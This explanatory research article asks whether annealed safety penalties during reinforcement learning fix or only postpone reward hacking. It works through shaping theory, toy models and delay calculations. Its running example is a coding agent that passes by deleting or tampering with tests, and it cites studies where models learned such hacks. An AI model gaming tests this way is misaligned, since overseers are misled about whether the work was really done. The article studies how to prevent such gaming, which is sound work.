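# Do Annealed Safety Penalties Fix Misbehavior or Only Postpone It?

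## What an annealed penalty is and what would count as a fix

An annealed penalty is a temporary deduction from the reward used to train an artificial agent, applied when the agent does something its designers do not want. The designers lower the penalty's weight on a schedule during training, often to zero. Engineers use these penalties for robots, game players and language models, sometimes for safety and sometimes only to keep early training stable. The dispute is about whether the suppressed behavior returns once the penalty is gone.

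### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring the results of its actions. The agent observes a situation and picks an action, the environment responds, and a reward function gives the result a number. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. For a language model, an action is choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode is one complete attempt at a task.

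Language models mostly learn by policy-gradient methods. The training program has the current policy make a batch of attempts, scores them, and compares each score with the average. It then adjusts the network so that the actions in above-average attempts become a little more likely and those in below-average attempts a little less likely. A run may repeat this training step hundreds or thousands of times. The adjustment depends only on the score, so it reinforces an attempt that got its score by a trick as much as one that got the same score by doing the task.

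A coding agent can get a passing grade by repairing its code or by deleting the test that exposes the bug (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *HACKTRACE*). *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment built around that choice. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test in another, and may edit both. The proxy reward, the score that training maximizes, is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, the quality the designers want, is 1 if the model has really solved the puzzle. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true one. In this environment, it is any attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

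The example used throughout takes its numbers from Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. A coding agent can honestly solve 80 percent of its tasks, while cheating the tests always works, so honest work earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1.0. The difference of 0.2 is the underlying incentive, which is the extra reward that misbehavior earns once every temporary term is gone. The example assumes the 0.8 stays fixed, but a real agent may get better at honest work during training, which would shrink the gap.

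### Adding a term that fades

The general form is short:

total reward = task reward − λ(t) × cost

The cost measures the unwanted behavior, λ (lambda) is the penalty weight, and t is how far along the process is. Suppose the cost is 1 for every cheat and 0 otherwise. When λ is 0.5, cheating earns 0.5 and honest work earns 0.8, so the training signal favors honesty. Once λ drops below 0.2, it favors cheating. This reversal happens before the penalty reaches zero, and how long before depends on the schedule. The table shows three common schedule shapes, each starting at λ = 0.5.

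| Schedule | Penalty weight at training step t | When cheating starts to pay more |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.5 before step 500, then 0 | step 500 |
| Linear | 0.5 × (1 − t/1000) up to step 1000, then 0 | after step 600 |
| Exponential | 0.5 × 2^(−t/200) | after about step 264 |

The exponential weight never reaches zero, but at step 1000 it is about 0.016, which is far too small to matter against an incentive of 0.2.

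The threshold assumes that the monitor catches every cheat and that the agent commits to a way of working before it knows whether honest work will succeed. If the monitor catches only half of all cheats, the average penalty halves, and λ has to stay above 0.4. An agent that can tell when it is stuck compares cheating with an honest failure, which earns nothing. Khalifa and colleagues' penalties allow for this comparison. An honest pass earns 1, a hack earns 1 − p and a failure earns 0, with p set at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even under the largest penalty, a hack earns 0.25 more than giving up. The penalties still brought hacking below 20 percent in the model they were tested on, and larger penalties worked better.

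Penalties on unsafe acts are the most direct kind of term, but much depends on what the designer counts as an unsafe act. Khalifa and colleagues penalize only hacks that succeed. Jiang and colleagues instead subtract a monitor's score from the reward. They train the monitor to recognize attempted shortcuts whether or not they work, because they reason that training should discourage failed attempts too.

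A KL penalty instead lowers the reward according to how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, a fixed earlier version of the network. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it the most popular way, as of 2026, to keep a language model from changing too much in pursuit of a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it is used because a policy that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit that reward's errors. In practice, the program computes the penalty for each token by subtracting the logarithm of the reference model's probability for that token from the logarithm of the current policy's probability, then multiplying by a weight, β (beta). At a β of 0.005, the penalty is about 0.02 for a token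 that the reference model would choose 1 percent of the time and the current policy chooses half the time. That is small compared with a reward of 1, but the penalties add up over a response, which can run to hundreds of tokens.

A KL penalty applies to any behavior that is unlikely under the reference model, whether that is an inventive honest solution or deleting a test. It therefore discourages cheating only to the extent that the reference model seldom cheats.

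The last kind is the shaping bonus, an extra reward for apparent progress, which enters the formula as a negative cost. Its defining feature, according to Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the agent trains on the task reward plus the bonus, but designers judge it on the task reward alone. If the bonus is badly chosen, the agent can end up pursuing it instead of the task. In a 1998 bicycle experiment that Bahrpeyma recounts, an agent rewarded for progress learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus without reaching the goal. Potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a score assigned to each state, provably avoids this by leaving the best policies unchanged.

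Engineers do fade these terms in working systems, though often for reasons other than safety. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *ReToolSQL*, trained a model to write database queries and lowered its KL weight in steps, from 0.005 to 0.001 to 0. They wanted the early penalty to keep the model's outputs varied so that it could explore. *KDRL* (2025) uses a KL term that pulls the model toward a stronger teacher, and lowers the term's weight linearly to a floor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the weight by the training round number, and compares this schedule with reference resets, which replace the reference model with the current policy.

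### Three clocks

"The penalty fades" can mean three different things, depending on what t counts.

Usually t counts training steps, as in the table. Every attempt the agent makes at a given step faces the same penalty weight, and the weight falls as training continues. The agent cannot do anything within an attempt to reach the later period, when the weight is lower.

But t can also count steps inside a single episode, so that an unsafe act is penalized heavily in the first minute and lightly in the tenth. The agent may then be able to get around the penalty by waiting. Bahrpeyma keeps separate indices for the agent's steps in its environment and for revisions of the shaping rule, since the two need not move together. Language-model training already has settings that change within an episode. *Let it Calm* (2025) describes a sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of token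 is, that starts high in each response and falls as the response gets longer. Temperature is not a penalty, but a designer could make a penalty weight depend on response length in the same way.

A penalty may also keep its full weight until training ends and disappear only when people start using the model, since a model in use typically receives no reward. In this sense every training penalty is temporary. While the network is frozen, no reward is teaching the agent to cheat again, so a return of misbehavior would need a different explanation. Either the agent already tended to cheat in situations that training did not cover, or somebody has started training it again.

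### Fixed or postponed

To test whether an annealed penalty fixed the misbehavior, researchers can track the share of attempts in which the agent cheats after the penalty is gone, while training continues on the remaining reward. The penalty fixed the misbehavior if that share stays low, and only postponed it if the share later climbs back. If the penalty never reaches zero, it makes sense to start measuring when it no longer outweighs the underlying incentive to cheat.

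Applying the definitions requires a threshold between rare and common misbehavior. *SimHack* (2026), a study of predicting reward hacking before training starts, defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts hack. If onset comes at step 500 without a penalty and at step 5,000 with one, the penalty has delayed onset by 4,500 steps. Half is a lenient threshold for safety, and a designer might prefer 1 percent, but the comparison works the same way.

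A comparison run without the penalty helps show whether the penalty caused a low rate of cheating afterwards. The penalty deserves no credit if the agent would never have discovered the cheat anyway, or if someone repaired the tests while the penalty was fading and so removed the incentive to cheat. A single run can show that a penalty only postponed cheating, but no run can show that a fix lasts beyond the number of steps trained.

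A low rate of misbehavior when the penalty ends is weak evidence of a fix. *SimHack* reports that a policy that hacks little at first may find the exploit during training and amplify it quickly, and that the onset of hacking can come at very different times for the same starting policy, depending on the training recipe. Khalifa and colleagues saw something similar without an annealed penalty. They first trained several models on example solutions, about 1.2 percent of which were hacks, then applied reinforcement learning with the proxy reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B both began with hacking rates near zero, but Qwen's rate peaked between 80 and 90 percent while Llama's stayed near zero throughout.

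### The best policy and the policy that training reaches

In the running example, once the penalty is gone, the best policy for the remaining reward is to always cheat, regardless of what penalties were applied earlier. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the corresponding point about KL penalties, that when β is zero the objective depends only on expected reward and no longer refers to the original model.

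Training, however, changes the policy in small steps from its current state rather than jumping to the best one. For many common types of policy, Murphy guarantees that such methods converge to a local optimum, a point that no small change improves. Even when training can reach the best policy, it can be slow to do so. In Geodesic's model, the push on each action equals its probability times its advantage, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. If a policy has only the two options and cheats half the time, the average reward is 0.9, the advantage of cheating is 0.1, and the push toward cheating is 0.05. If it cheats one time in a hundred, the advantage is nearly 0.2 but the push is only about 0.002. At one time in a million, the push is 0.0000002.

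Real training estimates that push from sampled attempts, so a cheat that is never sampled contributes nothing. If the probability of cheating stays at one in a million, 100,000 attempts have only about a 10 percent chance of containing a cheat.

In Geodesic's simulations, a policy that started with little probability on hacking learned the honest solution first, then turned toward hacking with enough further training. The group notes that this particular model always ends up at the highest-reward action if updates are exact. With small random batches, runs from the same starting point had reached quite different policies by the time training stopped.

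*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem on how long "eventually" can be. It concerns a constructed problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six and is trained by a plain policy-gradient method with exact updates. Average reward rises, but the best response becomes exponentially rare, and training then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. The exponent grows as the policy is required to be closer to the best one. The paper treats this as a failure because the lost response is the one the designers want. In the running example, the highest-reward response is cheating, so the same effect would help the designers. But the theorem describes a worst case built for the proof, with a separate parameter for each response. A large network shares its parameters across tasks, so a change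 learned on one task can make cheating more or less likely on another. Neither the theorem nor the toy model includes that.

People who think a fading penalty only postpones misbehavior focus on the policy that earns the most reward. The incentive of 0.2 to cheat remains after the fade, so they expect continued training to lead the model to exploit it. Those who think a fading penalty can fix misbehavior focus on the policy that training actually reaches. By the end of the fade, cheating may be so rare, or honest work so well established, that the remaining incentive doesn't bring cheating back within any practical training run. A third view is that the penalty should depend on measured violations instead of a fixed schedule. It would then be a constraint multiplier, a weight that rises when violations exceed a set limit and falls when they are below it.

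## The case that a fading penalty only postpones misbehavior

Once a penalty has faded to zero, the reward is the same as if there had never been a penalty, so cheating again earns the coding agent the most reward. The penalty's only remaining effect is on the network's current weights, which are the starting point for further training. If training keeps moving the policy toward higher reward, a different starting point can change how long the agent takes to start cheating, but not whether it does. The argument applies equally to step, linear and exponential schedules, because they all end at the same reward or very close to it. On this view, the designer should repair the tests or keep the penalty permanently, since only a change to the final reward changes the behavior that training eventually produces.

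The mathematics behind this view comes mostly from work on reward shaping, where researchers had the opposite concern. They trusted the task reward but not the extra terms added to it, so they looked for terms that would speed up learning without affecting the final behavior.

### Why designers wanted shaping to leave no trace

People who make this case usually cite the bicycle that rode in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to learn both to balance on a bicycle and to ride it to a particular place. The first experiments rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent therefore rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, earning reward on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

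Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a few positions in a row with a goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every move toward the goal also gives a bonus of 3, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives -1, so going forward and back gives 1. With no discounting and no time limit, an agent that keeps moving back and forth eventually collects more than the 100 it would get for finishing.

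The fix is to subtract 3 from the reward for every move away from the goal. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus, so heading straight for the goal is the best plan again.

### The theorem and its proof

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this repair into a general theorem in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward of

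F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that scales down a reward for each step the agent waits for it. In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the potentials of the positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9, so each move forward gains 3 and each move back loses 3. The theorem guarantees policy invariance, which means that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

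Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potential-based shaping to conservative fields in physics, such as gravity. A hiker who returns to the trailhead has gained no height overall, whatever the route.

The proof that this form is sufficient takes only a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its total shaping reward, with each step discounted, is

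[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second. Later pairs cancel in the same way, so the sum after T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks toward zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀).

The agent's policy doesn't affect its starting state, s₀, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. The best policy is still best, and Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. Tasks that end need one further condition, usually that the final state has a potential of zero.

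Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a necessity result. As Bahrpeyma explains it, a shaping reward must be potential-based if it has to preserve optimal policies with no assumptions about how the environment behaves or what the task rewards. Any other form will change the best policy in some environment, but not necessarily the one the designer is using. For instance, a penalty of 0.1 on cheating is not potential-based, but it still leaves cheating worth 0.9 and honest work worth 0.8, so cheating remains the best policy.

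### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains more concretely what happens to the shaping reward. The proof concerns Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of Q-values, each estimating the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. After every move, the program shifts the relevant Q-value part of the way toward a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

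Wiewiora compares two learners that go through the same sequence of experiences. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives none, but every Q-value in its table starts out higher by the potential of the state. Writing Q for the first learner's table, the gap between target and current estimate is, for each of them:

- with shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)
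- with altered starting values: r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two expressions are equal because Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′ and can move outside the maximum. Both learners therefore make identical updates, and their Q-values always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect a learner that chooses actions by comparing their Q-values. Most common selection rules work this way, including always taking the action with the highest Q-value, and doing so except for an occasional random choice.

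A potential-based penalty on an unsafe state is therefore equivalent to starting with a pessimistic estimate of that state's value, which experience then corrects. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) state in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, rewards are bounded, and both exploration and the learning rate decline to zero.

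The correction can be quick. Suppose each update moves the estimate for an episode's last action 10 percent of the way to its target, which doesn't depend on any other estimate. A starting value of −5 then contributes about −0.5 to the estimate after 22 updates and about −0.03 after 50.

Bahrpeyma warns against extending this equivalence to neural networks, where changing one estimate also alters others. A language model trained by policy gradients may have no Q-values to initialize. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the equivalence also fails when the potential changes during training, because no initial Q-values can account for the later changes. Policy invariance still holds in that case if the program computes each difference using each state's potential at the time the agent visited it.

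### The dilemma for safety penalties

A designer might try to use the theorem to build a safety penalty with a mathematical guarantee by giving an unsafe state a potential of −5 and every other state zero. Without discounting, the agent loses 5 units of reward when it enters the unsafe state and gains 5 when it leaves. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes this cancellation as the general mechanism of shaping, which adds a potential on one move and subtracts it on the next.

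Even with discounting, the penalty cancels out however long the agent stays in the unsafe state. With γ at 0.9, the agent loses 4.5 for entering the state, gains 0.5 for each further step inside it, and gains 5 for leaving. If it leaves on the next step, the discounted gain is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which cancels the loss. If it never leaves, the gains of 0.5 continue forever, and their discounted value is also 4.5.

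Suppose that the coding agent is in the unsafe state if it has tampered with the tests, and that the end of the episode counts as leaving that state. The table compares this refunded charge with the ordinary penalty of 0.5, ignoring discounting.

| Reward in force | Honest work | Cheating | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.8 | 1.0 | Cheat |
| Charge of 5, refunded at the end | 0.8 | 1.0 | Cheat |
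| Penalty of 0.5, no refund | 0.8 | 0.5 | Work honestly |
| The same penalty after it has faded to zero | 0.8 | 1.0 | Cheat |

A refunded penalty leaves cheating optimal even while the penalty is at full strength. The ordinary penalty makes honesty optimal, so it can't be potential-based, and cheating becomes optimal again once the penalty is gone. The designer can therefore have a penalty that never changes the best policy or one that changes it only while it lasts. This conclusion uses only the sufficiency half of the theorem, not the more delicate necessity result.

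More flexible forms of shaping have the same problem. Bahrpeyma reviews Generalized Reward Matching, which allows a bonus to depend on everything that has happened so far in an episode. It preserves the optimal policies provided the program subtracts the whole bonus by the end of the episode. Another method in the review, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping, drops this requirement and instead adjusts the bonus at each step so that an action that is worse under the task reward stays worse under the combined reward. Honest work is worse than cheating under the coding agent's test score, so this adjustment would preserve cheating's advantage.

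The postponement argument applies when cheating earns even slightly more than honest work under the final reward. If the two earn exactly the same, both are optimal, and a temporary penalty could decide which one the agent settles on. A designer who removes the whole incentive to cheat might therefore need only a temporary penalty to break the habit.

### Advice that fades by design

Potentials are hard to write by hand. A person can easily advise an agent to push a cart in the direction its pole is leaning, but would struggle to assign every state a number so that the differences between states express that advice. A 2015 method called dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA) was designed to convert advice into potentials automatically.

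The designer writes an ordinary bonus for advised actions, and the program learns a second table of values, Φ(s, a), from the negative of that bonus. Once the values settle, each entry equals minus the bonus plus γ times the next entry. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = bonus, so the agent receives the designer's bonus as a difference of potentials.

The potentials now belong to state-action pairs, which complicates the guarantee. Shaping lowers each action's value by that action's own potential, so different actions in the same state shift by different amounts. The agent therefore has to add the potentials back before comparing actions. DPBA's inventors argued that it should add back the initial potentials, which they set to zero, so their agent added nothing back.

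In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), who included one of DPBA's inventors, found the mistake by reworking the telescoping sum. For an action at time t, the sum reduces to minus the potential at time t, so the initial potential is the right correction only for the first action the agent ever takes. After that, an agent that adds nothing back compares values that still contain the advice, which in effect makes the advice a permanent bonus.

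They demonstrated the flaw on a two-by-two grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal square and 0 otherwise, and a bad adviser gave it 1 for each move away from the goal. The agent learned with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the next action the agent actually takes. Over 50 runs, the agent with DPBA did not converge to the shortest path. Raising the initial share of random moves from 10 percent to 30 or 50 percent didn't help.

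Adding back the current potential fixed this, and the agent found the shortest path despite the bad adviser. But when the adviser instead rewarded moves toward the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to the potentials of advised actions, which grow steadily more negative while the agent is still learning. The correction uses the latest and most negative potential, whereas the earlier shaping rewards came from less negative ones. It therefore subtracts more than the shaping has contributed so far, which makes good actions look worse.

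Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward and keeps the advice in a separate table Φ, again learned from the negative of the bonus. When choosing greedily, it picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. With C at 50, the advice fades out over 50 episodes. The advice is annealed like the terms in the earlier examples, but it biases the choice of action instead of the reward.

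Behboudian and colleagues also used two larger tasks. In the first, the agent started in the top left corner of a 20-by-20 grid and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right, with at most 10,000 moves per episode. The advice was a bonus of 1 for moving right or down. In the second, cart-pole, the agent pushed a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps, earning 1 per step. The advice was a bonus of 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole was leaning. They averaged the grid results over 50 runs and the cart-pole results over 30.

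| Method | Misleading advice, 2-by-2 grid | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| DPBA | Fails to reach the best policy | Faster than no advice on both larger tasks |
| Corrected DPBA | Reaches the best policy | Slower than no advice on the 2-by-2 grid |
| PIES | Reaches the best policy | Slightly faster on the 2-by-2 grid, clearly faster on both larger tasks |

The experiments support the claim about good advice better than the claim about bad advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested misleading advice only on the four-square grid, so for larger tasks only the mathematical argument supports the claim that the method protects against it. They also chose the speed of the fade to suit the quality of the advice, using a C of 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one on that grid. A designer who doesn't know in advance whether the advice is good can't do this, although any finite C eventually takes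 the weight to zero.

### When the good advice is about safety

In these experiments, advice is misleading if following it lowers the task reward. Safety advice is often misleading in this sense. Telling the coding agent not to cheat reduces its average test score from 1.0 to 0.8, so PIES would treat that instruction as it treats the bad adviser on the small grid. If the goal square on that grid contained a hazard that the reward function left out, the adviser who rewards the agent for moving away from the goal would be giving good advice. The experiment's numbers would be the same, and the agent would still learn to walk to the goal once the weight had decayed.

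This difficulty did not arise with the good advice in the larger tasks. Moving right or down is already the quickest way to the reward, and pushing in the direction the pole leans helps keep it up, so the task reward alone was enough to sustain the behavior by the time the advice faded. The results are therefore good evidence that temporary help can speed up the learning of behavior the task already rewards, but they give little support to the idea that it can prevent misbehavior the task reward encourages.

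A more recent robotics method relies on the same protection. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show pairs of images to a small vision-language model, ask which one is closer to completing the task, and train a potential function on the answers. The model makes mistakes, but the method can tolerate them because a wrong answer reduces only the gain in learning speed and does not change the optimal policies. If the designer instead asked the model which image looked safer, even correct answers would not change the optimal policies, because the guarantee holds whether or not the potential is accurate.

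In shaping research this indifference is an advantage, because the designers trust the task reward. In the coding example the test score is only a proxy, and the penalty carries information that the proxy lacks. A method that guarantees the final policy will depend only on the proxy therefore loses that information.

### Optimal policies and finite training

The main weakness of the postponement argument is that the invariance theorem only ranks policies by their returns. It does not predict which policy a learner will have reached after 10,000 or 10 million steps. Bahrpeyma explicitly separates the question of how policies rank from the question of which one a learner reaches.

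Even an ideal potential can leave a learner far from the optimum. In one of their 2025 experiments, on a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko set each state's potential to its true value under the best policy. Every optimal move then has a shaped reward of zero and every other move has a negative reward, so the agent can in principle recognize a good move the first time it makes one. Learning converged quickly when all Q-values started at zero, but it had not converged after 100,000 training steps when they all started at 1 or at −1.

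If the agent's initial estimates are too high, it tries every action, possibly several times, before the estimates fall far enough to separate good actions from bad. If they are too low, the first mediocre action it tries can look better than everything it hasn't tried. The agent then keeps choosing that action, and only random exploration can reveal something better.

A safety designer would want something like that second failure, with honest work as the mediocre action and cheating as the better-rewarded one that the agent rarely tries. Wiewiora notes that when Q-values start below their optimal level, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. If a penalty leaves the agent similarly pessimistic about cheating, the postponement could outlast any practical training run. That depends on how the agent explores and updates, which the theorem doesn't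 cover. Q-learning's convergence guarantee assumes that the agent keeps trying every action forever, so it doesn't apply to an agent that has stopped trying to cheat.

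## The case that a fading penalty can leave a lasting fix

A policy-gradient agent learns about cheating only when it cheats. If no attempt in a batch contains a cheat, the scores are the same whether the penalty is at full weight or gone. People who expect a lasting fix start from this fact and see reward less as a goal the agent seeks than as a signal that reinforces what it has just done. A penalty that makes cheating rare enough also removes the experience that would teach the agent that cheating is rewarded again.

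People and organizations show the same pattern. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call it the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. Learners who repeat what has worked stay biased against options that at first looked worse than they are. According to Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, the bias lasts because learners avoid the options they underrate and so never correct those estimates, while they do correct overestimates because they keep choosing the options they overrate.

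A coding agent that has tried cheating only with a penalty of 0.5 in place would value cheating at 0.5 and honest work at 0.8. If it always picks the option it values more, it never learns that cheating is worth 1.0 once the penalty has faded. Denrell and March add that this bias weakens when learning is slow or imprecise, so a safety designer who wants the bias to last would prefer a learner that commits quickly.

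### A head start for honest work

The postponement dispute is partly about how much a starting point matters, which Geodesic studied with its toy models of July 2026. The policy in these models chooses among honest work, hacking, and a third option that earns nothing. It is a softmax policy, so each option has an adjustable score, and the option's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all three exponentials. Geodesic trained the policy both with exact updates, which average over every possible attempt, and with updates estimated from small groups of sampled attempts.

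Under exact updates, a policy that starts out equally likely to work honestly or hack moves straight toward hacking, whereas one that rarely hacks at first moves toward honest work before turning to hacking. For example, suppose a policy works honestly 95 percent of the time, fails 4.9 percent and hacks 0.1 percent, so the average reward is 0.761. The push toward honest work (probability times advantage) is 0.95 × 0.039, or about 0.037. The push toward hacking is 0.001 × 0.239, or about 0.0002. Honest work therefore gains ground on hacking even though hacking earns a higher reward. This continues until failures are only about half as common as hacks. After that, the policy can't increase its reward much except by hacking.

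With sampled updates, the outcome also depends on chance. Some starting points looked safe under exact updates for the number of steps Geodesic ran, but some sampled runs from those points happened to draw a hack early and then learned it.

The head start can last forever if the two behaviors earn the same. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove this for a policy that mixes several fixed ways of behaving and learns only how much weight to give each. Their theorem assumes exact, continuous gradient updates and has two parts:

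- The weight of any behavior that earns less than the maximum goes to zero.
- If two behaviors tie for the maximum and one starts with more weight, the ratio between them keeps growing.

The proof tracks the exponential of minus each behavior's score, so a smaller number means a more likely behavior. When two behaviors earn the same reward, the difference between their numbers stays constant. If they tie for the best reward, both numbers shrink, so their ratio grows. For example, if the numbers go from 2 and 3 to 1 and 2, the more likely behavior goes from 1.5 times as common as the other to twice as common. When rewards differ, the difference between the worse behavior's number and the best one's grows at a rate proportional to the reward gap. Most of the proof shows that this difference grows without limit, which drives the worse behavior's weight to zero.

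In the running example, the first part implies that honest work, which earns 0.8, eventually disappears. The second part applies if someone fixes the tests during the fade so that cheating also earns 0.8. Honest work then keeps the lead that the penalty gave it, and extends that lead as long as the policy still does things that earn less. Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the runner-up, here cheating, vanishes or settles at some positive share.

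One of their experiments shows a lead growing in a real language model. They trained Gemma 3 1B on transcripts from three invented characters who answer multiple-choice questions labeled with a year. Each character answers questions up to its own cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuses later ones. The first character supplied 80 percent of the transcripts, the second 15 percent and the third 5 percent. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled 2025 then rewarded the second and third characters equally, since both answer them. The second character rose to 81 percent of responses, leaving at most 19 percent for the third, so the second character's lead over the third grew from about 3 to 1 to at least 4 to 1.

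### How long the head start lasts when cheating pays more

When the only options are honest work and cheating, the delay has an exact formula. The calculation below is an illustration made for the running example, not a published result.

Let p be the probability of cheating and θ (theta) its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A θ of zero means even odds, and a p of 10 percent corresponds to a θ of about −2.2. The expected reward is 0.8 + p(0.2 − λ(t)). Plain gradient ascent with a step size of 1 moves θ at the rate

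dθ/dt = p(1 − p)(0.2 − λ(t))

The factor p(1 − p) equals 1/(2 + e^θ + e^−θ). Multiplying both sides by that denominator and integrating shows that the quantity

2θ + e^θ − e^−θ

changes at the rate 0.2 − λ(t). It falls while λ is above the threshold weight of 0.2 and rises afterwards.

If λ is 1 for 100 updates and then falls linearly to 0 over the next 100, the total penalty is 100 + 50 = 150. The incentive adds 0.2 per update, so it takes 150/0.2 = 750 updates to cancel the penalty's effect.

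| Update | Penalty weight | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.2% |
| 180 | 0.2 | 0.9% (lowest point) |
| 500 | 0 | 1.8% |
| 750 | 0 | 10% |
| 883 | 0 | 90% |

Without the penalty, cheating would reach 90 percent at about update 133. From update 750 on, the penalized run repeats the unpenalized one exactly, 750 updates late. The delay depends only on the total penalty, not on the shape of the schedule. Giving each option its own score, as in a two-option softmax, makes θ change twice as fast and lowers the minimum cheating rate to about 0.4 percent, but the delay is still 750 updates.

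In this model the penalty only postpones cheating, but the postponement can be long. Each update at a weight of 1 delays cheating's return to its starting rate by five updates. If the designers know in advance how long training will run, they could hold the weight at 1 for the first fifth of it, and cheating would not return to its starting rate until the final update. Such a run might count as a fix under the working definition, which covers only the steps actually trained.

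The delay also grows as the incentive shrinks. If honest work improved from 0.8 to 0.9, the incentive would be 0.1 and the same penalty would delay the misbehavior by 1,500 updates. The penalty can bring about that improvement itself, because it gives the agent more practice at honest work. The toy model in *Physics of RL* includes this effect. It assigns one skill to solutions that reason about the grader and another to solutions that don't, and each skill improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it. Both skills have the same ceiling, so the advantage of one over the other can disappear with practice. For the coding agent, this works only if it can learn to solve the remaining 20 percent of tasks.

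Real networks may also pause at policies that do not earn the most reward. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend a theory of Bayesian learning to predict that training moves in stages from simple policies with lower reward to complex ones with higher reward. They tested this on an agent that looks for cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top left corner about a third of the time and anywhere else otherwise. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each change, lost reward fell sharply and the measured complexity of the policy rose sharply.

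Training could settle on an honest policy in this way, but only if that policy is simpler than the cheating one. Deleting a test is plausibly simpler than repairing a program, and if so, this tendency would favor cheating.

### From rare to extinct

In the calculation above, cheating never gets rare enough to escape notice. If the probability of a cheat stays at p, the chance that n independent attempts contain none is

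(1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. At 0.9 percent, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 56 percent chance of containing no cheat, but 1,000 attempts have well under a 0.1 percent chance. To have a 95 percent chance of never drawing a cheat in a million attempts, the policy would need a p of about 5 in 100 million.

Plain gradient updates approach such low probabilities very slowly, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks each update as cheating gets rarer. With λ held at 1, p falls roughly as 1/(0.8t), so it would take about 1.25 million updates to reach one in a million. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, with sampled updates in problems with a single decision, action probabilities cannot decay faster than about 1/t, and the learner tries every action infinitely often with probability 1. *Small steps no more*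 (2025) proves that such a learner ends up at the best action with any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward.

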